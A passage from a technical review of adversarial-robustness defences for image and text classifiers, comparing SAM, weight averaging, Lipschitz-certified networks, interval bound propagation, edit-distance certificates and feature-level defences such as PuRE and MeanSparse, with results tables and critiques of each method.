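The rest of the gain does not look like gradient masking, since SAM's advantage over SGD on CIFAR-100 was almost as large under AutoAttack, which includes a black-box attack (14.0 points), as under ordinary PGD (14.8 points).

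The gain depends on the network. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, SAM added 11.9 points of robust accuracy for PreActResNet-18 but only 2.4 for a wide network and 2.9 for an image transformer. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, SAM raised robust accuracy from 2.5% to 10.3%. Adversarial training reached 32.8% but lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

Variants of SAM did no better at ρ = 0.4 on CIFAR-10. ESAM, which reduces SAM's extra computation, reached 51.6% robust accuracy. ASAM, which scales the weight change to the size of the weights, reached 40.4%, though the same ρ is not equivalent in ASAM and SAM.

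### SAM as a substitute for adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy has priority. SAM looks favourable compared with adversarial training at 8/255, which lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 18 points. But a developer who needs protection only against much smaller changes can use adversarial training with changes of that size.

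Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 16/255 reached 57.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 against attacks with double that budget. This was more than twice SAM's robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was 4.4 points lower than SAM's and 2.2 points lower than SGD's.

On CIFAR-10, even this small sacrifice almost disappears. Wei and colleagues tested similar networks with ten steps of PGD:

| Training | Clean | ℓ2 32/255 | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 2/255 |
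|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 51.7 | 39.6 | 8.9 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 15.6 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 16/255 | 94.5 | 84.5 | 82.2 | 61.7 |

Weak adversarial training had almost the same clean accuracy as SAM and about 20 points higher robust accuracy at the ℓ2 budget. SAM's protection also shrinks quickly as the budget grows. On CIFAR-100 at ℓ∞ 2/255, SAM raised robust accuracy from 1.7% to 6.5%, while adversarially trained networks reached between 31% and 52%. Neither paper tests SAM at the usual 8/255, where its robust accuracy would probably be close to zero.

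SAM also saves less training compute than Wei and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare it with ten-step adversarial training, which adds ten times the compute of ordinary training, whereas SAM only doubles the total. But single-step adversarial training needs about as much compute as SAM, though it risks catastrophic overfitting. That risk is probably lower at small perturbation budgets.

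SAM did better than adversarial training in one result, against Pixle, a black-box attack that rearranges pixels. On CIFAR-100, SAM with ρ = 0.5 had 8.1% accuracy under this attack, and the network adversarially trained at ℓ2 16/255 had 5.7%. Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of change it covers, while SAM does not assume a particular kind. Both accuracies are too low to be of much practical use.

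SAM is therefore best seen as an improved way to train an ordinary classifier. For a developer who would otherwise use no defence, it adds some robustness and usually some clean accuracy, but doubles the training compute.

### Results on text

The link between weight and input changes is more direct in a text classifier, because the embeddings are weights. When SAM perturbs all the weights, it also moves the embeddings, somewhat as PGD and FreeLB do. But SAM uses the same perturbation for the whole batch, and a single small limit covers the total change to the embeddings and the rest of the network. It is therefore unlikely to move a word's embedding as far as those of its synonyms.

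Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on Rotten Tomatoes with ρ = 0.05. They attacked it with an improved version of the Genetic attack and with a particle-swarm attack, which moves a group of altered texts towards the most damaging ones found so far. They compared SAM with adding adversarial sentences to the training data. The table gives clean accuracy and each attack's success rate in per cent, where a lower success rate is better.

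| Training | Clean accuracy | Genetic | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4 | 84.1 | 22.7 |
| SAM | 84.6 | 74.5 | 17.1 |
| Augmentation, Genetic | 84.0 | 71.7 | 22.1 |
| Augmentation, particle swarm | 83.8 | 86.8 | 16.9 |
| Augmentation, TextFooler | 83.6 | 72.9 | 21.1 |

SAM raised accuracy under the Genetic attack from about 13% to 22%, and under the particle-swarm attack from about 65% to 70%. Adding adversarial examples from one of these attacks to the training data gave slightly better protection than SAM against that attack, but little or none against the other. Augmentation with TextFooler, a third attack, is a fairer comparison. It was slightly better than SAM under the Genetic attack and worse under the particle-swarm attack. SAM also avoids the search for adversarial sentences that augmentation requires.

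This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it comes from one small model and one dataset. Both attacks are guided by the classifier's scores, so a change in confidence could explain part of the gain. Testing SAM after temperature calibration, and comparing it with PGD or FreeLB training, would show whether it adds anything to existing text defences.

### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging is another way to reach flatter minima, and it needs no extra gradient computations. It made PGD-trained networks more robust in Pan and Yao's benchmark. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares it to an ensemble of networks from different points in training. Because the averaged weights form a single network, each input needs only one forward pass, rather than one for each member of an ensemble.

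Most of the evidence comes from adversarial training, where weight averaging addresses robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, the loss on adversarial examples keeps falling for training images but eventually rises for test images (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021). *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proposed averaging to get the benefit of an ensemble without adversarially training several networks.

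In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), weight averaging added 1.41 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, or 0.73 points when the network also trained on extra images. Replacing the plain adversarial training objective with TRADES added 1.11 points. Weight averaging also kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the choice of when to stop training mattered less.

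Weight averaging does not always help. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) tested it on a wide network with several training objectives. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.35% to 53.98% with PGD training and from 53.16% to 54.31% with TRADES. With MART, it fell from 50.95% to 48.94%, and clean accuracy fell by six points. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that the average can also overfit late in training, as it includes more overfitted weights.

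Adversarial weight perturbation combines SAM's weight changes with adversarial training, so each update uses altered images and altered weights. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it raised the robust accuracy of ℓ2 adversarial training from 84.8% to 86.3% and clean accuracy from 89.2% to 89.7%. With ℓ∞ training, it raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. These tests added weight perturbation to adversarial training, so they don't show that flat minima can replace it.

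### Flat regions with wrong labels

A flat loss around an input does not mean that the classifier labels it correctly. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, measured the sharpness of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights W:

κ = ‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

Here h is the list of features that enter the last layer, and pⱼ is the probability of class j. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network is undecided and 0.02 when it is 99% confident, whether or not it is right.

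κ, a measure of sharpness, was tracked during ten steps of PGD at 8/255 on four kinds of network. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until about the third step, as images crossed the boundary between classes, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The attack had reached a flat region where the network misclassified images with high confidence. Networks trained adversarially with larger budgets were sharper around the images by this measure, despite being more robust. Attacks on language models showed a weaker version of the pattern and rarely reached a truly flat region.

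*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, made trained networks flatter by multiplying their last-layer weights by up to 50. The loss then stayed almost constant along most of an attack's path before rising steeply. But this scaling is equivalent to dividing the temperature by the same factor, which removes no adversarial examples, so a network can become much flatter by this measure without becoming harder to fool.

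Walter and colleagues conclude that the region flatness protects around each input is too small to prevent changes of label. They also use κ to derive a limit on how much the loss can rise in that region. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that this limit is wrong. The derivation leaves out the loss gradient because the average gradient is zero at a minimum of the training loss, but the gradients of individual examples can be nonzero and still cancel out.

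Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, x = 1. Two have label 1 and one has label 0, so the best prediction is a probability of 2/3 for label 1. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss of a label-1 example by 0.0023, over 210 times the supposed maximum of 0.000011. Opazo also changed the last-layer features of five CIFAR-10 networks by up to 0.3% of their length, and the loss rose by more than the curvature term for every image tested.

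The measure κ can also differ between networks that make identical predictions. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but can make κ arbitrarily large. These problems with κ do not refute the accuracy gains measured for SAM, which does not use it. But a classifier with a low κ still needs to be tested with attacks.

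Opazo gives a corrected bound that restores the missing gradient. If the last-layer features change by d, the loss rises by at most

‖d‖ · ‖g‖ + D² · ‖d‖² / 8

where g is the loss gradient with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. Applying this bound to images also requires the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers, which limits how far the features can move when an attacker changes the image.

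## Networks with a provable limit on their sensitivity

Developers can build a network with a limit on its sensitivity that holds for every input. They can then prove, for a given input, that no change within a certain distance alters the prediction. Gradient penalties and flat minima make a network less sensitive around its training images, but they don't set such a limit.

Such a certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

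Certifying is also a separate task from predicting. An operator can certify a test set once to learn how robust the classifier is, then deploy it without certifying new inputs. Certifying inputs in deployment is worthwhile only if the operator acts on the result, for instance by sending uncertified inputs to a person. The networks in this section usually need about one forward pass to predict. Some need no extra passes to produce a certificate, while others can take several minutes.

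### The margin certificate

The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the most that its logits can move per unit of change in the image, with both measured in ℓ2. To change the label, an attacker has to close the margin M between the two highest logits. The shortest way to do so lowers the first by M/2 and raises the second by M/2, which moves the logits a distance of M/√2. The prediction therefore cannot change within

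radius = M / (√2 · L)

With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.35. Papers usually test at 36/255 (0.14), 72/255 (0.28) and 108/255 (0.42), so an image with this margin is certified at the first two radii but not the third. If L is known in advance, computing the certificate takes one subtraction and one division after the ordinary forward pass.

Rescaling the logits cannot inflate this radius, because it changes M and L by the same factor.

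Every ordinary convolutional network has a Lipschitz constant, but its exact value is usually unknown. The product of the layers' constants gives a simple upper bound. If one layer can at most double a change and the next can at most triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most six. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and the constant of ReLU is 1.

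The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is often far higher than the network's actual constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged and have a constant of 1. With ten layers of constant 2, the product is 1,024, and even a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of only 0.007.

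*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a margin of only 0.34, which gave it a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Keeping every layer at 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Layers that shrink their inputs meet this condition, but they also shrink the margin. Most designs therefore use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal weight matrices. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, which keeps the product of the layer constants close to the network's true constant.

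An early method, Parseval Networks, adds a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix W:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The penalty is zero when the weight matrix W is orthogonal. But training trades the penalty off against the classification loss, so the weights end up only close to orthogonal and the Lipschitz constant can exceed 1.

Reparameterisation enforces the limit exactly. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and a fixed formula such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ) turns any θ into an orthogonal matrix W, which gives a valid layer. In two dimensions, for example, θ − θᵀ has zeros on the diagonal and a and −a elsewhere, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle a.

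After training, the developer can usually compute W once and store it, so the layer runs at normal speed. But a convolution called SOC recomputes its exponential for every input, and some other designs need a Fourier transform and its inverse in each layer. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of orthogonal layers, reports a slowdown of about 10% compared with ordinary convolutions on ImageNet-scale tests.

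A third approach starts with orthogonal weights and changes them only by rotation:

W ← W · exp(A)

Training computes A from the gradient in a form that makes exp(A) a rotation. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use this method for networks with up to two billion parameters. Because each update is small, they replace exp(A) with a short approximation such as I + A + A²/2. The approximation stretches vectors by about one part in ten million for a two-dimensional rotation of 0.03 radians. The errors add up, so training restores exact orthogonality after each pass through the data.

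LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter on a single channel preserves the length of every input only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, assuming the image wraps around at its edges. Such a filter can only shift the channel and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some features and leaves the rest unchanged. This preserves length, whereas ReLU can reduce it by setting negative values to zero.

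A constant of 1 is of little use if the margins are tiny, so training also has to enlarge them. One suitable loss is

max(0, √2 · L · ε − M)

where M is now the correct class's lead over the best wrong class. At ε = 36/255 and L = 1, the loss demands a lead of 0.20. An image with a lead of 0.15 adds 0.05 to the loss, and one with a lead of 0.5 adds nothing. Many networks use smoother versions of this idea.

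### Certified accuracy on images

The table gives Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The last three columns show certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius. The extra data are synthetic images.

| Network | Parameters | Extra data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | 136M | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68M | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
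| LipNeXt (2026) | 64M | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256M | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68M | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 512M | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Training data matters more than architecture for these networks. At a radius of 36/255, adding synthetic images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points, while LipNeXt beat BRONet by only 0.6 points at a similar size. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

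Networks with this guarantee still score lower than adversarially trained ones. One adversarially trained PreActResNet-18 in Zhang and colleagues' SAM experiments had 89.2% clean accuracy and 84.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 32/255. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, which has over 20 times as many weights, had 85.0% clean accuracy and 73.2% certified accuracy at the slightly larger radius of 36/255. The true gap in robustness may be smaller, because a network can resist every attack on an image without having a margin large enough to prove it.

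These radii are also small. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of 36/255 evenly over CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, each value changes by only 0.65/255. To cover every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, the certificate would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and therefore a margin of 2.46.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1. Each pair in the table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

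| Network | Parameters | Extra data | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | No | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86M | No | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86M | Yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | No | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | No | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt gained 3% at the smaller radius over BRONet trained without extra data. The gain over BRONet trained on synthetic images was 0.5 points of certified accuracy and 4.7 points of clean accuracy, with 23 times as many parameters. The certificate adds no forward pass, but running a classifier with two billion parameters takes a lot of computation. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 16 points below the average of the adversarially trained ImageNet models in *VanillaBench*.

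Transformers do not fit this approach easily. An attention layer computes both the values it mixes and the mixing weights from its input, so it multiplies parts of the input together. Such products have no fixed Lipschitz constant, just as the slope of x² grows without limit as x grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The proofs also depend on correct software. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below. If a program stops at 1.0 when the constant is 1.1, it reports a radius 10% too large. Methods that bound the constant from above avoid this error. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. GloRo's reference code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.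 LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, so its guarantee depends partly on rounding errors.

### Training with interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is better suited to ℓ∞ budgets. It passes a whole box of images through the network, keeping a lower and an upper bound for every value. If the box has centre μ and half-widths r, a layer with weights W and offsets b gives a new box with

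μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| · r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU applies to both ends of each interval.

Suppose two inputs are 0.5 and 0.2, and the attacker can change each by 0.1. One neuron adds them and the other subtracts the second from the first:

- The sum has centre 0.7 and half-width 0.2, so it lies between 0.5 and 0.9.
- The difference has centre 0.3 and half-width 0.2, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.5.

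ReLU changes neither interval because all the values are positive. Let the correct class's lead be the first neuron minus the second, minus 0.1. The interval for the lead has centre 0.3 and half-width 0.4, so it runs from −0.1 to 0.7. The proof fails because this interval includes negative values. But the first input cancels out in the subtraction, leaving twice the second input minus 0.1, so the lead actually lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and no attack can succeed.

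The bound is loose because the box lets the two neurons vary independently, so it includes the case where both equal 0.5, which no allowed input produces. Here the interval is twice as wide as it should be. If each of ten layers doubled the width this way, the interval would be about a thousand times too wide.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues found that training can make these weak bounds tight (*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, 2018). Training combines the ordinary loss with a worst-case loss, which uses the lower bound on the correct class's logit and the upper bounds on the others. The box starts small and grows during training.

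This probably explains much of the lost accuracy. Every non-zero weight widens the box, even if its effect cancels out in the real network, so training discourages comparisons between neurons like the one in the example. This restricts the patterns the network can use.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the box with a tighter shape, the convex hull of a ReLU's possible inputs and outputs. For inputs between −1 and 1, the box allows an output of 1 even when the input is −1, which the hull excludes. Surprisingly, the loosest bounds have worked best in training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to loose bounds being smoother and more continuous than tighter ones.

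Newer methods recover some accuracy by mixing interval bounds with adversarial training. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the worst-case loss and the loss on a PGD example, and SABR passes only a small box around such an example through the network. Simple interval bounds certify fewer images on networks trained this way, so evaluators use branch and bound. This splits the problem into cases, for instance with a particular ReLU on or off, and bounds each one separately until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

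De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image for this step. He also trained his networks to imitate the features of an adversarially trained teacher with the same seven-layer architecture. The table compares them on CIFAR-10. Its figures are percentages, and certified accuracy was measured on the first 500 test images.

| Budget | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Certified | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
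| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| 8/255 | Certified | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |

Certified training lowers clean accuracy by 6.7 points at 2/255 and 23 points at 8/255, in addition to the drop from adversarial training. It also lowers accuracy under AutoAttack. The teacher's certified accuracy is zero because the verifier could not prove any of its predictions robust within the time limit, which does not mean the teacher is easy to fool.

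Certified training reduces clean accuracy much less on easy tasks. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.1, *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, reports 99.18% clean accuracy for MTL-IBP and 99.50% for ordinary training.

Progress at larger budgets has stalled. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned four methods with the same automated search. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four gave broadly similar results, and plain IBP was still among the best for developers who prioritise clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues also found that the common practice of choosing settings on the test images had inflated earlier results. De Palma notes that Lipschitz-based networks do better than interval training at 8/255.

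Verifying the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. With a limit of 100 seconds, it took 208 hours and identified the same best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. Verification doesn't slow the deployed classifier, but branch and bound is too slow to be practical for certifying images as they arrive. Kaulen and colleagues recommend developing networks that are quick to verify instead of allowing ever longer time limits.

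### Boxes around synonyms

Interval bounds also work on text if the box contains the embedding of every word the attacker may use. For each coordinate, the box runs from the lowest to the highest value among the original word and its allowed substitutes. If "film" has the embedding (0.2, 0.9) and its only substitute, "movie", has (0.4, 0.7), the box runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first coordinate and from 0.7 to 0.9 in the second. This box is larger than the convex hull that ASCC searches.

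*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* used this method to cover every combination of synonyms at once. The table gives a small convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB reviews, in per cent.

| Training | Genetic attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Augmentation | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The attack's upper limit and the proof's lower limit are less than a percentage point apart, so this network's robustness to the listed synonyms is known almost exactly. Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. The network reached only 86% on the training reviews, so it was underfitting.

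Training took two to four times as long as usual. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while running the Genetic attack on them took over three hours. The method needs a box that fits the synonyms closely, so the network first passes each word's embedding through a trainable layer, which can rearrange the synonyms to fill the box better. Without that layer, certified accuracy on the development set never exceeded 52.2%.

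For an LSTM, certified accuracy was 63.0%. ASCC made LSTMs more robust to the Genetic attack than interval bounds did, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how often a better attack could succeed.

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), Huang, Stanforth and colleagues limited the attacker to a few substitutions per text. A box around all the substitutes would be too large for this limit, because it allows every word to change at once. Their method starts with all texts that contain one substitution. For a limit of two, it doubles each text's difference from the original and takes the convex hull of the results. The hull contains any text with two changes, A and B, because that text lies halfway between the text with A doubled and the text with B doubled.

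The first layer has to process every version of the text with one substitution, up to 722 versions for an AG News article when the substitutions are typos. The remaining layers need only two passes, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper bounds.

Huang and colleagues also checked their proofs by trying every allowed text, which gives the exact robust accuracy. A typo could replace a character only with that of one neighbouring key. The table gives percentage accuracy with up to three changes per film-review sentence and up to two per AG News article.

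| Task | Training | Clean | HotFlip | Every allowed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, typos | Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| | Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| | Interval bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews, synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| | Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| | Interval bounds | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| AG News, typos | Ordinary | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
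| | Adversarial | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| | Interval bounds | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

Adversarial training appeared slightly better than interval training against typos in film reviews only because HotFlip missed many successful attacks. For example, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" reversed a prediction that HotFlip had failed to change. For synonyms, where a sentence had at most 5,136 variants, compared with 1.4 million for typos, the two kinds of training differed by only two points.

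All these networks are shallow. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable certificate for BERT, because the bounds grow exponentially with depth.

### Certificates under edit distance

Interval bounds require a text of fixed length, so they do not naturally cover attacks that insert or delete characters. Levenshtein distance covers these attacks because it counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) built character-based classifiers with a known Lipschitz constant under this distance, using a method they call LipsLev.

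The layers inside a network process sequences of vectors, not characters, so LipsLev needs a matching distance for them. It aligns two sequences and adds up the distances between paired vectors, plus the length of every vector left without a partner. The limit on how far one edit can move the lead of class y over class j is then a product of three numbers:

G = ‖w_y − w_j‖ · M(K) · M(E)

M(E) is the length of the longest embedding or the greatest distance between two embeddings, whichever is larger. M(K) is the sum of the sizes of the convolution's weights at each position in its window, because every character passes through all those positions as the window slides along the text. The first factor is the distance between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer.

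The certified number of edits is the lead divided by G, rounded down, for whichever other class gives the lowest result. If the lead is 2.6 and G is 1, no two edits can change the label. Training keeps G at 1 or below by dividing each layer's output by that layer's constant. The developer can build these divisions into the finished weights, so one ordinary forward pass is enough for both the prediction and the certificate.

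The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks with one convolutional layer. "Exact" is accuracy when the evaluator tries every text within one edit of the original, and times are in seconds per text. Each row uses the vector norm that certified the most texts at one edit. The Fake-News results cover only 50 articles.

| Dataset | Clean | Exact, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits | Time, exact | Time, certificate |
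|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 38.80 | 13.93 | 29.12 | 0.0097 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 18.69 | 1.83 | 2.31 | 0.0022 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 31.37 | 5.90 | 130.49 | 0.0047 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 75.33 | 978.94 | 0.0140 |

In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, LipsLev was between 900 and about 140,000 times as fast as trying every text. That is three to five orders of magnitude, although they describe it as four to seven orders of magnitude faster than existing methods. They also adapted the interval method of Huang and colleagues to insertions and deletions. The adapted method certified 61.5% of IMDB reviews at one edit, almost twice as many as LipsLev, but it took slightly longer than trying every text and could not handle two edits.

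Longer texts are easier to certify. On SST-2, certified sentences averaged 127 characters and uncertified ones 98. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest this is because one edit changes the meaning of a longer text less. The network's design may also contribute. It adds up features over the whole text, so a long review can build up a large lead, while each edit can reduce that lead by at most 1.

The constraint severely reduces clean accuracy. On SST-2, networks of the same design scored 86% to 89% without it and 63% to 67% with it. Always choosing the more common class would score about 56%. Penalising G during training instead of fixing it did not help. A weak penalty left networks with almost no certificates, and a strong one produced networks that gave nearly every text the same label. Embedding-based adversarial training changes BERT's clean accuracy by only about one percentage point,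 but it doesn't guarantee robustness.

A larger network would not be enough to extend LipsLev to current text classifiers, because attention has no fixed Lipschitz constant and most transformers read tokens, not characters. A single typo can change how the tokeniser divides a word, replacing several tokens. *AdaptDel* (2025) instead certifies robustness to edits with randomised smoothing, deleting random parts of the text, but this requires classifying many altered copies of each input.

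## Changing the features inside the network

Limiting the sensitivity of every layer usually lowers clean accuracy. Some defences instead keep most of the network unchanged and alter how it computes certain features, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. These changes apply to every input, so they can add a little computation at inference. They can also cause gradient masking.

### Removing a text's dominant direction

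PuRE, a defence for text classifiers from Wang and colleagues, works on the last layer of a language model. For each text, that layer produces a matrix X with one row of numbers per token. PuRE finds the direction v₁ along which the rows have the largest total squared length, and subtracts each row's component in that direction:

X ← X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ

Suppose a text has three tokens with the features (3, 1), (2, −1) and (1, −1). PuRE subtracts each token's component along the dominant direction, (1, 0), which leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1). If an attacker replaces the first word and changes its features to (5, 1), the average of the features moves by 0.67 without the subtraction but only 0.20 with it. The average still moves after subtraction because PuRE recomputes the dominant direction for each text, and the new word rotates it slightly. If the features become (3, 2) instead, the average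 moves by 0.33 with or without the subtraction, so PuRE gives no protection against that change.

Wang and colleagues argue that very common words tend to line up with the dominant direction, which gives attackers a predictable weakness to exploit. Removing that direction spreads the features more evenly over the remaining ones. PuRE then applies an attention step that has no trainable weights, averages the rows and passes the result to the classifier. The developer fine-tunes the model in the usual way with these steps in place.

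The table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent. The third column gives the best result from PGD, FreeLB or TAVAT.

| Task | Ordinary | Best adversarial training | PuRE | Clean, ordinary | Clean, PuRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6.3 | 12.6 | 30.4 | 92.1 | 90.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 5.4 | 11.8 | 25.9 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| Customer reviews | 4.0 | 15.2 | 37.2 | 92.3 | 88.8 |
| Subjective or objective | 25.3 | 50.3 | 67.9 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
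| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 2.3 | 11.5 | 17.2 | 84.4 | 82.2 |

Removing the dominant direction accounts for only a small part of the gain. On SST-2, removal alone raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 10.3%, the attention step alone raised it to 16.1%, and the two together raised it to 30.4%. Accuracy also depends on a scaling factor in the attention step, and ranged from 17.5% to 30.4% as this factor varied from 0.5 to 2.5. The best run's results are identical to those of the main SST-2 test, so Wang and colleagues probably chose the factor using the test sentences.

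Finding v₁ exactly for every text is fairly slow, so PuRE uses a faster method that first multiplies the matrix by a small random one. With this method, inference took 1.1 times as long as with ordinary BERT, and training took 1.2 times as long. With exact decomposition, the figures were 1.5 and 1.9. Such small overheads depend heavily on the implementation. In the same test, AdvFooler took 1.5 times the ordinary inference time, although Hoang and colleagues had measured an overhead of only 2.6%.

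The random method was also more accurate than exact decomposition under TextFooler, with 30.4% compared with 24.5% on SST-2, and 17.2% compared with 3.9% on MRPC. Wang and colleagues suggest that randomness both regularises the model and makes attacks harder to construct. The second effect would resemble AdvFooler's, and an attacker could weaken it in the same way, by averaging repeated queries. However, the random method was also more accurate on clean MRPC text, with 82.2% compared with 75.8%, so noise during the attack doesn't fully explain its advantage.

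Wang and colleagues did not test PuRE against an adaptive attack, though they acknowledge that an attacker who knows about it could look for changes at right angles to the direction it removes. They also used the TextAttack library's default settings and report no temperature calibration, a step that removed most of the apparent gain from high-temperature training. PuRE's results are promising, but its true gain could be much smaller than reported.

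The gain also varies between models. On SST-2, PuRE raised accuracy under TextFooler from 8.8% to 29.9% for a larger BERT and from 5.9% to 16.1% for RoBERTa. For Qwen2.5, a generative model with 494 million parameters, accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 5.7% to 9.1%, and accuracy under TextBugger fell slightly. Wang and colleagues attribute this weaker result to generative models having several dominant directions instead of one. Removing the top three directions from Qwen2.5 raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%. Removing five raised it only to 13.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 87.6%.

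### Flattening small variations in image features

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, modify an image network after adversarial training has finished. Their idea is that a feature's small variations around its average say little about the image but still give an attacker something to exploit. MeanSparse replaces values near the average with the average itself:

a′ = μ if |a − μ| ≤ α · σ, and a′ = a otherwise

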